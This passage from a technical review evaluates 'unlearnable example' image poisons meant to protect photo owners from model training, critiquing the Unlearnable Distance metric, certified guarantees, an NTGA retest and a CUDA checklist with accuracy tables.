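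The experiment also lacks a baseline in which a whole network is trained on the same 5,000 clean images. Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, also 5,000 images, and reached 82.30%. A trainer with that many clean images would therefore do better to train on them directly than to reuse features learned from poisons. The 69.99% shows that those features contain information about the photographs, but it doesn't show that reweighting is a good way to use it.

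An owner who wants the network to learn nothing from her pictures should ask for this test, with a network with random weights and one fully trained on the clean images as baselines. The test may matter less to an owner who only wants to keep a company from getting an accurate classifier.

### Unlearnable Distance

Ye and colleagues measure the training process instead of its result. They argue that if data are truly unlearnable, changing the weights should barely change the training loss. For each layer l, they search for the small change v to its weights that alters the loss most:

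$$S_l=\max_{\|v\|_2\le 0.05}\big|\mathcal{L}(\theta_l+v)-\mathcal{L}(\theta_l)\big|.$$

A weight counts as "learnable" if its S is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the S values at each epoch of training on clean data are sorted into a high and a low group, and the midpoint between the groups is averaged over the epochs. The Unlearnable Distance is the average number of learnable weights (counted in groups, one for each layer) during training on protected data, divided by the average number for clean data. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, these averages were 0.62 with error-minimizing noise and 3.32 with clean data, which gives a distance of 0.187. Despite the name, a smaller distance is meant to indicate stronger protection.

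| Noise | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 distance | ImageNet subset accuracy (%) | ImageNet subset distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise | 26.52 | 0.187 | 1.20 | 0.011 |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 30.26 | 0.464 | 4.90 | 1.280 |
| DeepConfuse | 18.51 | 0.301 | 5.00 | 1.828 |
| Adversarial poison | 29.85 | 1.639 | 1.20 | 2.269 |
| Colored patches | 10.23 | 0.343 | 4.40 | 1.796 |
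| One-Pixel Shortcut | 11.98 | 0.157 | 3.30 | 1.430 |

Because adversarial poisons have a high distance, Ye and colleagues conclude that they are not true unlearnable examples. This fits the reweighting experiment, in which networks also learned a lot from the poisons. But an owner who wants the trainer's model to fail has no reason to prefer the method with the lower distance. On the ImageNet subset, models trained on error-minimizing noise and on adversarial poisons had the same accuracy, though the distances of the two methods differ by a factor of about 200.

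The measure also gives the wrong answer for some countermeasures. Adversarial training restores most of the accuracy lost to error-minimizing noise, but it reduced the distance from 0.187 to 0.120, which would indicate stronger protection. UEraser also reduced the distance, and it too restores most of the lost accuracy.

The comparisons between architectures seem to contain a calculation error. For adversarial poisons and One-Pixel Shortcut, the published distances for ResNet-50, SENet-18 and the vision transformer appear to have been divided by ResNet-18's clean value of 3.32 instead of each network's own clean value. Using the transformer's own value raises its distance for adversarial poisons from 0.584 to 1.69, so the results no longer support the claim that these poisons have a lower distance on stronger architectures.

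Unlearnable Distance may help researchers study how noise affects training. It cannot replace accuracy on clean images as a test of protection.

### What a certificate covers

Experiments can test only some of the networks a trainer might produce. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2025), presented at the NDSS security symposium, instead offers a mathematical guarantee for all networks whose weights are close to those of a surrogate.

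The owner trains the surrogate on protected data, then makes many copies and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the weights of each. Suppose that at least a fraction q′ of these copies have a clean accuracy of t or less. For any network whose weights lie within distance η of the surrogate's, at least a fraction q of its noisy copies then also have an accuracy of t or less, provided that

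$$q'=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\eta/\sigma\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To guarantee the limit for 90% of the copies at a distance of σ, it must hold for 98.9% of the surrogate's copies. At a distance of 3σ, fewer than one copy in 100,000 may exceed it, so the number of copies the owner has to test soon becomes impractical.

If the trainer's weights end up inside the certified region, this certificate's limit applies regardless of the training method, even if the trainer used adversarial training, compression or clean data.

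But the certified region is small. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the noise added to one copy typically has a length of about 3,300σ, over a thousand times a certified distance of 3σ. Training from different random weights will normally end far outside the region. The certificate also covers only the surrogate's architecture, and it limits the accuracy of noisy copies of the trainer's network rather than of the network itself.

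No certificate of this kind can cover every possible set of weights, because some sets produce networks that classify clean images well. A buyer should therefore ask for the certified distance and compare it with how far the weights move in real training runs, including runs that start from pretrained networks.

### An older claim retested

Yuan and Wu introduced NTGA in 2021 for owners who do not know which network the trainer will use. It relies on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly two images affect a network's weights:

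$$K(x_i,x_j)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)^{\top}\nabla_\theta f(x_j;\theta)\big].$$

For an extremely wide network, the neural tangent kernel is enough to predict the output after any amount of training. The owner can therefore calculate how a change to the training images would affect the loss on clean validation images, without training the network. The owner then uses gradient steps to change the training images in ways that raise that loss. Yuan and Wu reported that this method, NTGA, beat DeepConfuse when the owner did not know the trainer's network.

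In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) retested NTGA alongside seven other methods. They used standard training for a pretrained ResNet-50 and adversarial training with a radius of 4/255 for a VGG19. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent.

| Noise | Pretrained ResNet-50 | VGG19, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
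| NTGA | 55.32 | 83.41 |
| DeepConfuse | 40.21 | 84.91 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 30.76 | 72.41 |
| Adversarial poison | 76.56 | 85.11 |
| Colored patches | 47.30 | 85.84 |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 52.88 | 51.09 |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 32.21 | 12.20 |
| Autoregressive noise | 57.95 | 79.94 |

The adversarial training result is clear. Hapuarachchi and Xiong put accuracy on clean data at around 85%, so NTGA had almost no effect.

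The ranking under ordinary training is less reliable. Each method used its own default or recommended perturbation limit, so some perturbations were more visible than others. The network trained for only 30 epochs, at a low learning rate and without flips or crops. In the 2026 tests by Liu and colleagues, leaving out flips and crops weakened class-targeted poisons considerably, which may partly explain their last place here. The results contradict the original ranking of NTGA above DeepConfuse, but only for this training setup.

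Earlier results for NTGA had already varied. A ResNet-18 reached 16.27% accuracy in figures that Sadasivan and colleagues took from Fu and colleagues, and 40.78% in tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. The case against NTGA is still strong, because unrelated countermeasures, including orthogonal projection and UEraser, also defeat it. UEraser raised accuracy to 90.21%.

The retest also conflicts with an earlier result, and nobody has resolved the conflict. Hapuarachchi and Xiong fitted a linear classifier to NTGA's perturbed images, and it got 99.79% of the training labels right. They write that earlier studies had tested only the noise, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had tested the images too and got 31.48%, far less than for clean images. Sandoval-Segura's group also left NTGA out of their sample pictures because of the order of the public files. A mismatch between images and labels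 could explain the low figure. Anyone retesting an old method should first check that each released image still has the right label.

### A checklist, applied to CUDA

CUDA is a good example because Sadasivan and colleagues tested it more widely than most methods have been. The answers below are for CIFAR-10 unless the table lists another dataset.

| Question | Answer for CUDA |
|---|---|
| What is the lowest reported accuracy in ordinary training? | 18.48%, against 94.66% with clean data |
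| Do the results include the best epoch? | The main tables give one accuracy per setting |
| Are competing methods equally visible? | No: CUDA blurs images, while the others stay within 8/255 |
| What did the most successful trainer reach? | 53.02%, with a Wide ResNet and adversarial training |
| What happens with a pretrained network? | 42.42% after training all layers, 48.22% after training only a new final layer |
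| Do cheap countermeasures work? | Greyscale doesn't (20.12%); JPEG is not on the list of tests |
| Are the features still useful? | The list of tests includes no reweighting with clean images |
| Does protection hold when part of the data is clean? | Only partly, and the baseline is doubtful |
| Have other researchers tested it? | Yes: on Cityscapes, Sun and colleagues found that a segmentation network still scored 65.8%, against 79.4% with clean data |

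The paper reports 51.19% as the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10. That is the highest for a ResNet-18, but the table of other architectures includes a higher accuracy, 53.02%.

The results for partly protected data need the most care. With 80% of the images blurred, ordinary training reached 85.61% accuracy with the mix and 84.30% with the clean part alone, which would be a leakage of 13%. However, all four clean-only baselines match those of Huang and colleagues to two decimal places, so they almost certainly come from a different training recipe. The paper gives separate baselines for adversarial training, which reached 84.34% with the mix, 79.41% with the clean part alone and 89.51% with fully clean data. The leakage there is 49%, so the blurred images kept about half of their value for training.

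This evidence supports the claim that when CUDA blurs every CIFAR-10 image, the networks tested so far reach between 9% and 53% accuracy instead of about 95%. The claim should also state how strong the blur is. An owner considering CUDA should look at her own blurred pictures and try JPEG compression and sharpening on them before publishing.
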